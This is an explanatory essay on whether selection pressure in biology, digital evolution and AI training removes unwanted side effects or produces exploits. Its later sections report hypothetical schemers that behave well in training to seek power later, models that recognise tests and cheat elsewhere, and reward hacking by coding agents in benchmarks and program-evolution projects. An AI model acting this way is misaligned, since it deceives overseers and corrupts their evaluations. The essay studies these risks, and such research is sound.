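# Does selection pressure remove unwanted side effects or produce new ones?

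## What selection, a score and a side effect are

Selection is a process in which some members of a varied group leave more copies than others because of how they differ. Natural selection has shaped living things, breeders select crops and livestock, and engineers run selection on computers to produce robot controllers, circuits and programs. Developers of AI models use training methods that partly resemble selection. Each process favours something, such as offspring, speed or correct answers. The candidates that do best also have other properties that nobody asked for, which may be harmful, harmless or occasionally useful.

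Researchers disagree about what happens to these side effects as selection continues. One view is that selection removes them, because a property that doesn't help its carrier usually puts it at a disadvantage. Another is that selection produces them, along with exploits, which are ways of scoring well without doing the job. A third is that neither is true in general, and that the outcome depends on whether the property is more common among high scorers or low scorers.

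### Copying, variation and selection

*Avida*, Ofria and Wilke's guide to a software platform for evolving programs, starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's definition that evolution occurs wherever there is replication, variation and competition. This can happen in computer memory as well as in DNA. The biologist Richard Lewontin's list of conditions, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, includes an explicit requirement that offspring resemble their parents. Otherwise, the success of one generation would not affect the traits of the next. The same entry distinguishes two uses of the word "selection". Some writers mean the entire cycle, while others mean only the step at which some candidates leave more copies than others. The narrow sense is more useful for tracing side effects, because mutation and luck can also change a property.

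Suppose engineers want a legged robot to walk. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) suggests an intuitive way to grade its attempts, which is to measure how far it gets before it falls. A computer generates a hundred random controllers, the programs that move the legs, then tries each one in a simulator and records the distance. It copies the controllers that moved the robot farthest, makes small random changes to the copies, discards the other controllers and starts again with the new hundred. The distance is the score, which biologists and engineers call fitness and people who train AI models call reward.

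Small advantages add up quickly in such a loop. Suppose that controllers leave copies in proportion to their score, and that a longer stride raises the score by 10 per cent. If *p* is the share of controllers with the longer stride, *a* their average score and *b* the average score of the others, the share in the next round is

*p′* = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

In a large population, a stride that starts in 1 controller out of 100 reaches 54 out of 100 after fifty rounds and 99 after a hundred. The formula leaves out luck, which matters most at the start. *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) points out that a new variant with an advantage *s* has only about a 2*s* chance of becoming established, or about one in five for a 10 per cent advantage.

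Selection pressure is how strongly a candidate's score affects its chance of being copied. Many programmers set it through the size of tournaments, in which the computer draws candidates at random and copies the best one. Larger tournaments increase the pressure, because a mediocre candidate often wins a tournament of two but rarely wins one of twenty.

### Written scores and open competition

Horse breeders who mate their fastest animals choose what counts as success, and so do engineers who write a fitness function, a formula that turns performance into a score. Lehman and colleagues contrast this with open-ended digital evolution, in which researchers set no target. Programs there compete for processor time or memory, much as organisms compete for food, and the score is the rate at which a program leaves descendants. An exploit is a departure from what someone intended, so a parasitic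 program that thrives in an open-ended world does not count as one.

The genetic algorithm is the basic tool for selecting by a written score. As Ofria and Wilke describe it, the computer starts with random candidate solutions, scores each one, keeps a subset chosen mainly by score, and varies the survivors through random changes or by mixing parts of them. It repeats these steps from scoring onward until some solution is good enough. A candidate might be a string of numbers that sets the length of a robot's legs and the timing of its steps. An outside program does all the copying, using whatever criterion the program's author wrote, and the string itself does nothing.

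In genetic programming, the candidates are computer programs. Koza and Poli present the method as an extension of the genetic algorithm that John Holland described in 1975. The programs usually take the form of trees. The expression (*x* + 2) × *y* has the multiplication at its root, with *y* on one branch and the addition on the other. To breed two programs, the computer replaces a branch of one with a branch from the other. To mutate a program, it replaces a branch with a random new one. It scores a program by running it on test cases and comparing the results with the desired ones. When it copies a program, it copies the whole tree, including any branches that don't affect the program's output.

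Self-replicating digital organisms are closer to nature, since each program must copy itself to have descendants. Thomas Ray's Tierra, the first successful system of this kind, started in 1991 with a single program 80 lines long. Ray set it no task, so the only pressure was to copy faster. The programs gradually shrank because shorter ones take less time to copy. Some lost essential instructions and used those of more complete neighbours, which Ray regarded as a form of parasitism.

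Avida, which Chris Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown began to develop in 1993, combines self-replication with rewards that the experimenter chooses. Each organism is a program that runs on its own virtual processor. Programs are typically 50 to 1,000 instructions long, with 26 possible instructions at each position. Variation arises because the copy command occasionally writes a random instruction instead of the correct one. The world has a fixed number of cells, so a newborn organism usually replaces another, which dies. In the default set-up, organisms receive extra processor time if they perform any of nine logic operations on numbers from their environment. Researchers therefore set part of the score, but their rewards affect selection only to the extent that they speed up replication.

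### Training without a population

Most AI models learn by gradient descent, which involves no population and no copying. It starts with one model, whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, the parameters. For each parameter the training program computes how the score would change if that value rose slightly. It then shifts all the parameters at once, by a small step in the direction that most improves the score. With *θ* for the parameters, *S* for the score and *α* for the size of the step, one update is

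*θ* ← *θ* + *α*∇*S*(*θ*)

where ∇*S* is the list of slopes, one per parameter. (Programmers usually write this as a reduction of error, which comes to the same thing.) Evolution depends on random changes, some of which happen to work. Gradient descent calculates beforehand which small change should work.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains models that act, whether the action is a chess move, a step or a written answer. The model tries an action and receives a reward, and training makes higher-scoring actions more likely in similar situations. With large models, this adjustment usually happens by gradient descent, so "RL" and "gradient descent" describe different aspects of the same training. RL has variation, because the model tries different actions, and a kind of selection, because successful actions become more frequent. This selection is among actions within one model, not among whole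 models.

An evolutionary algorithm scores a controller by its overall result and copies winning controllers whole, including any useless twitch. Some RL methods use what happened along the way to estimate which steps helped. Others use only the final reward, so they reinforce the twitch along with the steps that helped.

### Wasted energy, worn joints and a forward fall

Suppose the walking robot has a small battery and a ten-minute trial, with distance as the score. After many rounds, the best controller produces three behaviours that its designers dislike. The robot waves one leg in the air, which wastes energy, grinds its joints, and throws itself forward just before time runs out, which gains an extra metre. These behaviours relate to the score in quite different ways, though people easily call all three side effects of selection.

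The waving leg lowers the score because it drains the battery, so the robot covers less ground than an otherwise identical one that keeps the leg still. Any mutation that stops the waving gives its carrier an advantage. If waving shortens the distance by 1 per cent, then by the formula above wavers fall from half the population to about a quarter after 100 rounds and to less than 1 per cent after 500. In a small population they may never disappear. Gould and Lewontin note that when a disadvantage is no larger than about one divided by the population size, chance commonly spreads the inferior variant to every member. A 1 per cent disadvantage is at that limit in a population of 100 robots.

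If the joints fail after a month and the trial ends after ten minutes, the wear doesn't affect how far the robot travels. The score stays the same, so selection cannot act on the wear directly. The wear may still increase if it comes with something that raises the score, such as a fast, violent stride. In a two-month trial, the same wear would lower the score because the joints would fail before the end.

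The forward fall is an exploit rather than a by-product, because the extra metre it adds is part of the score the computer selects on. The designers wanted walking but scored distance, and falling adds distance. Karl Sims had a similar problem in 1994, when he evolved simulated creatures made of blocks. He scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Lehman and colleagues recount that the creatures became tall and rigid and toppled over, some with a somersault that carried them further. Sims stopped this by letting each creature settle before the scoring began. Further selection on the original score would not have favoured creatures that stopped falling, unless a way of walking appeared that scored higher.

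Much of the argument over whether selection removes side effects treats these cases as one. Examples of toppling creatures don't refute the claim that selection reduces wasted energy, and an efficient gait doesn't mean that the robot's joints are safe.

### Selection for and selection of

The philosopher Elliott Sober distinguishes selection for a property from selection of a property in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008). There is selection for a property when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. There is selection of a property when organisms with it are fitter on average than those without it, whatever the cause.

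In a 1984 passage reproduced on the blog Hodges' Model (2017), he illustrates this with his son's toy. A closed cylinder contains balls and a stack of discs whose holes get smaller from top to bottom. When the child shakes the cylinder, each ball drops until it meets holes too small for it, and the smallest balls reach the bottom. Balls of the same size happen to share a colour, and the smallest are black, so shaking collects the black balls at the bottom. This is selection of black balls but selection for smallness, because a ball's colour doesn't affect how far it drops.

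Colour and size coincide perfectly in the toy, so counting the balls can't show which of them mattered. Jerry Fodor, the philosopher Sober was answering, thought this was a deep problem for Darwinism. Natural selection involves no mind that chooses, and Fodor believed there are no general laws about which traits are fitter. He concluded that nothing would make it true that selection was for one trait rather than another that always occurs with it. Sober replied that causal facts make it true, and that biologists often have excellent evidence of them, as with selection for DDT resistance in agricultural pests. An experimenter can find out which trait matters by separating the two. In the toy, a small pink ball would drop to the bottom and a large black one would stay near the top, showing that size matters and colour doesn't.

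For the robot, there is selection for a fast stride and, if that stride grinds the joints, selection of worn joints. Engineers could check this by fitting tougher joints. If those robots go just as far, the wear itself didn't contribute to the score. With the forward fall, by contrast, there is selection for falling. There is selection against wasting energy, but if waving a leg is part of a gait that gains more distance than the waste loses, there will also be selection of robots that wave.

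Gould and Lewontin made a related point with an example from architecture. A dome that rests on round arches leaves tapering triangular spaces between them, which they called spandrels. In St Mark's in Venice, artists filled these spaces with mosaics that fit so well that a visitor might take the pictures for the purpose of the design. The spaces came first, as a by-product of putting a dome on arches. (Strictly they are pendentives and carry the dome's load to the columns, as Steadman, in *the spandrels of san marco or rather the pendentives*, explains, though he grants that this hardly touches the biology.)

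Living bodies have parts like this. Gould and Lewontin cite an analysis of breeding experiments in which selecting mice on body size alone also changed their brain size. A line that gained 10 per cent in body size would gain 3 or 4 per cent in brain size. They also warn against inferring a part's origin from its present use, because a by-product may become useful only after it has arisen.

### A question that evidence can answer

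"Does selection remove side effects?" is too vague to test, because the answer can depend on the score, the property and the number of rounds. A testable version specifies all three and adds a comparison: after a set number of rounds of selection on a given score, is a particular property that adds nothing to that score more or less pronounced than in a similar population without that selection? The comparison is necessary because mutation and chance also change properties.

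Researchers can answer this by measuring the property separately from the score over many rounds. They can then make the property count in the score, break its link with the properties that already count, or raise the selection pressure, and see whether the trend changes. Exploits need a different measurement because they raise the score by definition. For these, researchers can measure whether the gap between the score and how well the system does the designer's intended job widens or narrows as selection continues or grows stronger.

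## The view that selection removes side effects

In *On the Origin of Species*, Charles Darwin argued that natural selection is "continually trying to economise". One of his examples was the barnacle. Most barnacles build a large shell, but those that live as parasites inside other barnacles have no use for one and have largely or completely lost it. In the text reproduced by Darwin Online, he reasons that an animal that spends less food on a useless structure has a better chance of surviving, so selection favours even a slight reduction.

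Some people expect selection to remove side effects in general. They argue that a side effect either causes errors or uses energy, time or memory that could have raised the score. Candidates with the side effect therefore score lower than otherwise identical ones and leave fewer copies. Because copying is imperfect, variants without the side effect keep appearing, and given enough rounds, one of them takes over. Nobody has to notice the side effect or understand its cause. On this view, if a side effect persists, the obvious remedy is more selection.

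### The balance between mutation and selection

Biologists call the removal of harmful variants purifying selection. Mutation works against it by producing the same variants again, and about a century ago the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane worked out where the two processes balance. Let *q* be the share of the population with a harmful variant, *s* its cost as a fraction of the score, and *u* the chance that a mutation creates it when a candidate is copied. While the variant is rare, selection reduces its share by about *sq* each generation and mutation adds about *u*. The share stops changing when these are equal, at

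*q* ≈ *u*/*s*

With a mutation rate of 0.00001 and a selective disadvantage of 0.01, the harmful variant settles at one candidate in a thousand. If the disadvantage were ten times larger, it would settle at one in ten thousand.

Selection therefore keeps a harmful side effect rare but doesn't eliminate it. If a program has a thousand places where mutation can independently cause a defect with this rate and reduction in fitness, the average copy has one defect, even though each particular defect is rare, and about 63 per cent of copies have at least one.

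Human genetics provides a test of Haldane's theory. People have two copies of most genes. A recessive disease affects only people with two faulty copies, and those with one are called carriers. If being a carrier did not reduce survival or reproduction, selection would act only on the few people with two faulty copies, and the share of faulty copies would settle much higher, at √(*u*/*s*). At a mutation rate of 0.00001, about 3 in every 1,000 copies would be faulty even if the disease killed every patient in childhood.

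Judd, Spence and colleagues (2026), in *Allele frequencies at recessive disease genes are mainly determined by pleiotropic effects*, compared this prediction with data on 796 genes linked only to recessive diseases. For nearly all of them, faulty copies were too rare to fit the prediction. Inbreeding makes faulty copies rarer by bringing them together in the same person, but it would explain the data only if almost every couple were first cousins. The researchers think it more likely that carriers have a small disadvantage in survival or reproduction that doctors don't recognise as illness. Such a disadvantage can matter because there are so many carriers. If one copy in 1,000 is faulty, carriers outnumber patients by about 2,000 to one, and a 0.1 per cent disadvantage to carriers removes as many faulty copies as the death of every patient.

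This supports the removal view, since a side effect that looks harmless may still reduce reproduction enough for selection to act on it. The evidence for this reduction is indirect, however. Judd and colleagues found that carriers of some faulty genes differ in traits such as body weight, which doesn't show that they have fewer children.

### Costs too small for selection to act on

The balance formula leaves out the luck that can spread a slightly inferior variant through a small population. To measure its influence, population geneticists compare the variant's chance of reaching every member with that of a variant that has no effect on the score. For a cost *s* in a population of *N*, the ratio is about

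*x*/(*eˣ* − 1), where *x* = 2*Ns*

In a population of 100, a variant that reduces fitness by 5 per cent has less than a thousandth of a harmless variant's chance of taking over. If the reduction is 1 per cent, its chance is about 31 per cent of the harmless variant's, and at 0.1 per cent it is 90 per cent, so selection barely hinders it. In a population of 10,000, the same 0.1 per cent reduction makes a takeover almost impossible. These figures fit Gould and Lewontin's threshold of about one divided by the population size.

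LaBar and Adami (2016), in *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations*, observed this limit in Avida, the platform for self-copying programs. They started with a program of 15 instructions and evolved populations of 10 to 10,000 programs for 250,000 generations, usually with 100 populations of each size. In populations below 100, many of the extra instructions that became permanent slightly slowed reproduction, while in populations above 100, on average, none did. Of the 100 populations with ten members, 47 died out after harmful mutations built up in their growing programs.

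The largest populations also evolved long programs, though, with a median length of 36 instructions, compared with 35 in the surviving populations of ten. Selection had blocked harmful additions, but rare additions that raised the score had spread.

Headcounts can also lead people to overestimate how well selection works. Its effectiveness depends on the effective population size, which measures how strongly chance affects who leaves descendants. *Bioenergetics and the Evolution of Cellular Traits* points out that this is usually far below the headcount. For example, a bacterial population that repeatedly crashes to a few survivors has an effective size closer to its low points than to its peaks.

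Selection removes slightly harmful traits slowly, even in a large population. *A Comparison of the Costs and Benefits of Bacterial Gene Expression* considers bacteria that make a protein they don't need, which reduces their fitness by 0.6 per cent. A mutant that stops making the protein needs 115 generations to double its share of the population, and about 2,300 to become common if it starts as one cell in a million. In the meantime, a strongly beneficial mutation may arise in a cell that still makes the protein, and the unneeded trait then spreads with the mutation. Biologists call this hitchhiking. It weakens selection against slightly harmful traits most when large improvements are frequent, as they often are in laboratory evolution.

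### Free side effects and missing variants

The view that selection removes side effects assumes that the side effect lowers the score and that a variant without it can arise. If the side effect lowers the score only slightly, a larger population or a longer run can still allow selection to remove it. Neither helps if one of the assumptions is false.

In living cells, the first premise holds surprisingly often. The bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* uses about 5 per cent of its genome to form spores, which lie dormant through hard times. When food is plentiful these genes are usually switched off, but the cell still has to copy their DNA whenever it divides. In *Evolutionary bioenergetics of sporulation*, Karakoç, Shoemaker and Lennon (2026) estimated that deleting about 1,000 letters of unused DNA, roughly one gene, saves enough energy for selection to favour the deletion. Their model combines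 energy use with measured mutation rates, and the result applies to bacteria, whose populations are enormous. Over long periods, such savings can help to shrink whole genomes.

In digital organisms, a side effect can persist under selection when it needs no extra code. In an earlier Avida experiment, researchers took programs that could perform several logic functions and rewarded only one, called EQU. Most of the unrewarded functions disappeared, but the descendants of two ancestors always kept one called OR. The researchers disabled the instructions one at a time and found that every instruction OR needed was also needed for EQU. Losing OR therefore offered no advantage, and damaging the instructions it used would have destroyed EQU too.

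In *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms*, Ostrowski, Ofria and Lenski (2015) rewarded one of two linked functions and took processor time away from programs that performed the other. Each set-up had 100 populations of 3,600 programs. Most of the linked pairs separated, because mutations produced programs that performed the rewarded function without the punished one. The removal view is right about these cases, since selection removed the side effect once it was punished. In some populations, however, a punished function called AND still increased because it was linked to EQU, which selection favored.

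The time it takes for a better variant to appear depends on how many mutations it needs. Suppose removing a side effect takes two particular mutations, each with a 0.00001 chance of occurring when the genome is copied, and either one alone is fatal. Both must then occur in the same copying, which happens once in ten billion copies. In a population of 10,000, this would take about a million generations on average. Stronger selection can't shorten that time, because selection has no effect on a variant that doesn't exist yet. Other mutations may reduce the harm sooner without removing its cause, a process biologists call compensatory evolution.

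### The atrophy argument in AI training

Some AI safety researchers have applied similar reasoning to schemers, a feared side effect of training. A schemer is a hypothetical AI model that behaves well in training so that it can later gain power to pursue some other goal. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, compares schemers with models that simply seek reward. Both might earn the same reward, but the schemer needs extra machinery. It must represent reward as a means to something else, and be ready to stop pursuing reward if a better route to its real goal appears. If training never offers such a route, this readiness goes unused and the machinery might atrophy, leaving a model that seeks reward for its own sake.

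The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *The goal-guarding hypothesis*, illustrates the idea with an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years in return for billions of dollars, which he plans to give away. After every brick, a machine adjusts his brain to make good stacking more likely and bad stacking less likely. Carlsmith doubts that the altruist would keep his values intact. He might come to love well-stacked bricks and lose interest in doing good with the money.

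A schemer that works out afresh on every task why it should behave well spends effort that could have gone into the task. Carlsmith roughly estimates that a model that can take up to 10,000 sequential reasoning steps would use about 0.1 per cent of its computation if it spent ten of them deciding to play along. He considers this larger than any saving from having a simpler goal, but warns that training may be too imprecise for the difference to matter. A change in when the developers stop training, for example, might have a larger effect. A schemer could also avoid most of the extra reasoning by storing the conclusion that it should do well in training. Training might then preserve that habit and discard the goal that led to it, even if this saved no computation.

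The reward provides no pressure to remove machinery that never affects a model's output during training, because small changes to that machinery leave the reward unchanged. Removing it also usually saves little computation, since a neural network of fixed size performs about the same number of calculations whatever its parameters contain, whereas a bacterium must copy its idle genes. The machinery could still decay as training alters the same parameters for other reasons, and some networks do go through a clean-up phase in which they lose machinery that is no longer needed.

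Biologists draw the same distinction for bacteria that have lived on glucose alone for more than 50,000 generations. Cooper (2014), in *The Origins of Specialization*, notes that these bacteria can lose an unused ability because a beneficial change damages it, or because mutations erode it when no selection maintains it. The second process would also erode abilities that people want to keep. If training never tests whether a model is honest in some situation, it does no more to preserve a disposition to be honest there than a disposition to scheme.

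Decay also doesn't necessarily make a schemer safer. Carlsmith points out that many long-term goals would give a model the same reason to behave well in training. A schemer whose goal is to make paperclips could drift into one whose goal is to make staples without any change in its reward.

A further limit, according to Redwood Research, is that developers test models before release and reject those that perform badly, which adds a second round of selection after training. A model that cares about passing these tests may have to give up reward to pass them, and a schemer would have the same reason to give up reward. Passing the tests would then involve the same mechanisms that were supposed to disappear through disuse.

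### Exploits as a phase

Exploits raise the score, so the removal argument doesn't apply to them directly. A practical version of the view relies on the people who write the score to notice the exploit and change the score so that the exploit no longer raises it. Further selection then favours candidates that do the job properly. Karl Sims made this kind of repair when he changed the scoring of his toppling creatures. On this view, exploits are a phase in development that ends when the score is repaired.

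*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes how AI developers can make such repairs by using a more robust training objective or by adjusting training in response to checks that the reward doesn't include. According to the same essay, many models probably finish training without some exploits that would have raised their reward, because they never tried them. Selection can only favour behaviour that arises, which helps developers here but offers little protection once a model explores more widely. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research tentatively expects models to exploit most errors in the reward if more than 90 per cent of training computation goes into outcome-based reinforcement learning, though he adds that people may notice and fix these problems.

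A repair works only if it penalises the exploit itself. Suppose developers find that a model cheats when given an easy chance, and train it until it stops. A model that no longer tends to cheat would pass the test, but so would one that recognises the test and cheats elsewhere. Redwood Research warns that repeated training against visible misbehaviour can favour the second kind of model, which is harder to detect. It recommends that developers keep some high-quality checks out of training and investigate why a change in training improved the results.

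## The view that selection produces side effects and exploits

Other people expect selection to produce side effects and exploits because any score describes only part of what its designer wants. Many different candidates can satisfy that partial description, and the ones that mutation reaches most easily are often not what the designer had in mind. Selection also does not stabilize traits that the score leaves out. On this view, exploits are a normal result of selection that works well, and longer selection gives them more chances to appear.

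### Many ways to earn the same score

Suppose a programmer wants to evolve a program that sorts numbers, and scores each candidate by whether its output is in ascending order. The programmer also wants the output to contain the same numbers as the input, but takes this for granted and doesn't score it. If the input is three whole numbers from 1 to 10, there are 220 three-number lists in that range that are in order, counting those with repeats, and only one is the right answer. A program that always returns 1, 2, 3 gets full marks on every test.

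It also matters how easily mutation reaches each solution. If a new candidate has a chance *e* of containing an exploit and a chance *c* of doing the intended job, the probability that the exploit appears first is

*e*/(*e* + *c*)

If one candidate in 10,000 is an exploit and one in a million is a proper solution, the search will find an exploit first about 99 per cent of the time. Gradual improvement can make this even more likely. A walking gait needs several joints to move in the right order and may score little until most of them do, whereas a robot that covers distance by falling gets a little farther with every increase in height.

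Once an exploit exists, it spreads like any other advantage. If candidates leave copies in proportion to their score, an exploit that doubles the score goes from 1 candidate in 100 to 91 in 100 within ten rounds. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that when AI agents write the candidate programs, a single exploit with an inflated score can supply most of the parents for later rounds and make the rest of the search almost worthless. If the exploit already earns the highest possible score, a candidate that does the job properly can only tie with it, so selection won't replace the exploit.

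*SpecBench* (2026) cites a 2022 proof by Skalse and colleagues that almost every stand-in for a true objective is hackable, meaning that raising the stand-in can lower the true objective. The proof doesn't show how often selection produces such exploits.

Selection can also make a design depend on conditions that stayed constant during selection. Adrian Thompson evolved the connections on a reconfigurable chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one, and after 5,000 generations a circuit did this perfectly. Lehman and colleagues report that it worked only at the temperatures in the laboratory and relied on manufacturing quirks of that chip. When Thompson disabled components that weren't connected to the main circuit, it performed worse, because they had been influencing it electromagnetically. He had scored every candidate in the same laboratory, so failing elsewhere didn't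 lower a circuit's score.

### A collection of surprises

The main evidence for this view is Lehman and colleagues' collection of anecdotes, which includes Thompson's circuit. The organisers sent a call to digital evolution mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose a "greatest hits" selection, as they call it, of 32 anecdotes from the work of more than 50 researchers. The people who ran the experiments supplied the accounts, and those whose stories were chosen became co-authors. Most of the stories had previously circulated only by word of mouth.

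The organisers sorted the anecdotes into four rough categories:

- misspecified fitness functions, where the score differed from what its author meant
- unintended debugging, where candidates took advantage of unknown faults in software or hardware
- exceeded experimenter expectations, where a legitimate solution went beyond what the researchers thought possible
- convergence with biology, where the results resembled something in nature, such as parasitism.

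Most of the exploits are in the categories for misspecified scores and debugging.

### Scores that left something out

Karl Sims's toppling creatures had a misspecified score. Their bodies evolved along with the simple neural networks that controlled them, so selection could act on height as well as on movement. A tall, rigid body has potential energy that falling turns into speed. A pole that topples about its foot moves its centre sideways by half its height. A taller body could therefore score higher without being any better at moving itself.

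GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving them, provides three more cases. It scores each program by the number of tests the program passes. When MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order.

In another GenProg experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores, although they were still clearly broken. One program had deleted the files, and the scoring code gave every program full marks because it had nothing left to compare. Deleting the files gave that program no advantage over the others, but selection could no longer distinguish good repairs from bad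 ones.

In the remaining GenProg case, the researchers had limited processor time to stop programs from running out of control. Some of the evolved programs slept forever, so they performed no computation and never reached the limit. Lehman and colleagues report that the researchers in all three projects eventually obtained properly repaired programs by changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour. Other teams found that candidates exploited the revised score too.

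An exploit can also depend on a regularity in the tests. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn, during their lifetimes, which objects were food and which were poison. The researchers changed the edible objects at random in every generation so that evolution could not build the answer into the networks. Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensor input. Because food and poison were always presented alternately, a network could do well by using its last reward to decide whether to eat next, without identifying the object. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

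Earlier work with a different method had identified two families of lens systems as probably the best possible. Gagné and colleagues evolved a design that was twice as good as either. It met every formal requirement without relying on a fault in the tests, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Any optical engineer would have ruled that out, but nobody had thought to include it in the requirements. Similarly, Marc Schoenauer's team evolved maps of underground rock to match the echoes from controlled explosions. The maps scored very well by a standard geological criterion, but an expert dismissed them as impossible.

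### Faults in the software

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft as they land on a carrier. The plane hooks a cable wound on two drums, and the software controls the pressure on the drums. A good score required low stress on the plane, cable and pilot. Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

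The solutions applied enormous braking force, which would have been disastrous on a real carrier. Feldt's simulator stored numbers in a limited space, and a number too large for that space rolled over to zero, like an odometer that has run out of digits. The simulator therefore sometimes recorded a huge force as zero, which meant no stress and a perfect score.

Nick Cheney and colleagues used a simulator to evolve soft robots made of small cells. To save computation, the simulator took longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, which it treated as more stable. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, and the long steps let their lowest cells sink into the ground before the program detected a collision. The program then pushed the buried cells upwards to correct the error, which gave the robots free energy and made them vibrate quickly across the ground. To stop this, the researchers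 raised the robots' minimum size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed how the simulator calculated its time steps.

Selection can also exploit faults in opponents' software. In a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin, students' programs competed at five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One student entered an evolved neural network whose move encoding let it choose squares extremely far away. Many of the other programs enlarged their record of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. The network won many games this way without playing well, and these wins counted toward its score.

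These cases are strong evidence that selection can produce exploits. In each, the researchers found out how the exploit earned its score, and the explanation doesn't rely on bad luck or weak selection. The collection contains less evidence about side effects that don't raise the score. The closest example is the temperature dependence of Thompson's circuit. But the anecdotes seldom include a comparison with a population that evolved without selection, and without one we can't tell how much of such a property selection caused.

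### Features nobody monitors

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, make a broader claim in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which includes a chapter titled "You Don't Get What You Train For". According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they argue that selection acts on behaviour and shapes the drives behind it only indirectly. For example, prehistoric people who sought out energy-rich food were more likely to survive, and selection gave their descendants a taste for sugar rather than a desire for calories as such. People now make sucralose, which satisfies that taste but provides no energy.

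Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar in AI models. Developers can't directly give a model a wish to be helpful, so they train it on external signs, such as whether people approve of its answers. The resulting drive might produce the behavior developers want during training but very different behavior once the model has more power over its surroundings. For instance, a model that sought expressions of happiness might drug people to obtain them.

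The book's online *Resources for Chapter 4* mentions the obvious objection that wanting the wrong things would be a disadvantage, so training would remove those wants. The sugar example suggests a reply. While sweet foods were nearly always rich in energy, a taste for sweetness put people at no disadvantage compared with a desire for energy, so selection had no difference to act on. The difference began to matter only when people could separate sweetness from energy.

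The book's other biological example, the peacock's tail, is less helpful here. The tail makes a peacock easier for predators to see and catch, but peahens prefer males with impressive tails. Natural selection favors traits that lead to more offspring, and the tail does this, so it is surprising only if we assume that selection favors survival alone.

Duncan Sabien, who endorses the book, gave a different example in an online comment. He wrote as a MIRI staff member but stressed that the argument was his own and that Yudkowsky and Soares had not reviewed it. Tigers look bright orange to people, but the deer and antelope they hunt have trouble telling orange from green. Selection favoured tigers that were hard for their prey to see, regardless of how they looked to people. Sabien expects that in AI models, too, the features developers know to select for will change as intended and the rest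 will drift in unexpected directions.

The tiger example shows that a feature can become conspicuous while selection works well on something else. It gives no reason to think that an unmonitored feature will usually change, or change for the worse. Whether it does depends partly on which variants arise. A critic in the same discussion objected that even if many possible models might pass a given test, training could still strongly favour the simplest of them. Critics also dispute how far evolution is a guide to AI training, and *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes a different comparison.

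### How often exploits occur

Anecdotes can't establish how common exploits are. Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising stories and picked the best, which excluded experiments that went as planned. They don't give the total number of experiments the contributors ran. Their 32 surprises would be about 3 per cent of 1,000 experiments, but about 0.03 per cent of 100,000. Some of the 32 also aren't exploits.

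An opposite bias makes exploits look rarer in the scientific literature than they are, because researchers who discover one usually fix the fault, rerun the experiment and publish only the final version. Lehman and colleagues think a mismatch between intended and actual selection is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises people. This is their judgement as experienced practitioners, and they leave a survey to future work. Even a survey would rely on researchers' own reports of surprise and would miss any exploit nobody noticed.

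To measure how often exploits occur, researchers need a fixed set of tasks, a record of every attempt and a way to recognise exploits without relying on someone being surprised. *EvilGenie* (2025) does this for AI models that write code. It alters the set-up of problems from an existing benchmark so that cheating is possible, then looks for exploits using tests the models haven't seen, AI judges, checks for edited test files and human review. The measurements in *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) began by accident, while researchers were looking for programming tasks of a suitable difficulty. They found that leading models differ in whether they exploit the tests, how often and to what extent.

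These benchmarks measure what models do after training. A high rate doesn't by itself show that selection caused the behaviour, since a model may also have learned it from human writing. The rate also depends on the model that generates the candidates. *SpecBench* compared three methods of searching for better programs with coding models and found that the choice of method affected exploits less than the model's capability did.

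Projects that evolve programs with language models are closer to the older experiments. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses language models to write the mutations. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using it for mathematics, calls exploits a frequent failure. One user described a program that created a new type of list and changed what "length" meant. An AI critic caught many common exploits before the experiments started, but others regularly emerged during evolution.

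*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes programs evolved to decide which parts of a language model's working memory to keep when space is short. Each program was supposed to return only the *k* most useful items. In two of the four runs in an early series, the programs ranked the items suitably but left out the instruction to drop all but the first *k*. They returned every item, so the language model discarded nothing and scored 95.6, the same as with its full memory.

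Leaving out that instruction is an ordinary programming mistake that would lower a program's score in most settings. Here it raised the score because the scoring code never checked how many items came back. In a later run, another program gained by changing code that was supposed to be off limits, because the software didn't enforce the restriction. Four runs are far too few to estimate a general rate, but finding exploits in two of them shows that exploits can occur often enough in an ordinary project to distort its results.

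### Surprises that were improvements

Selection on an incomplete score can also produce a better solution than its designer had in mind. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved simple two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. The textbook design steers the robot to the light by connecting each light sensor to the opposite wheel. Many of the evolved robots instead spun towards the light in loops. The researchers found that a very large range of settings produces spinning, while the textbook design needs a delicate balance found in only a tiny part of the range.

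This fits the claim that selection tends to reach the easiest solution rather than the expected one. But the spinning robots worked better than the textbook design, so the ease of reaching a solution is a poor guide to its quality. They still found the light at high motor speeds, when the textbook design couldn't correct its course quickly enough. They also coped better with differences between individual robots and were less likely to get stuck in corners.

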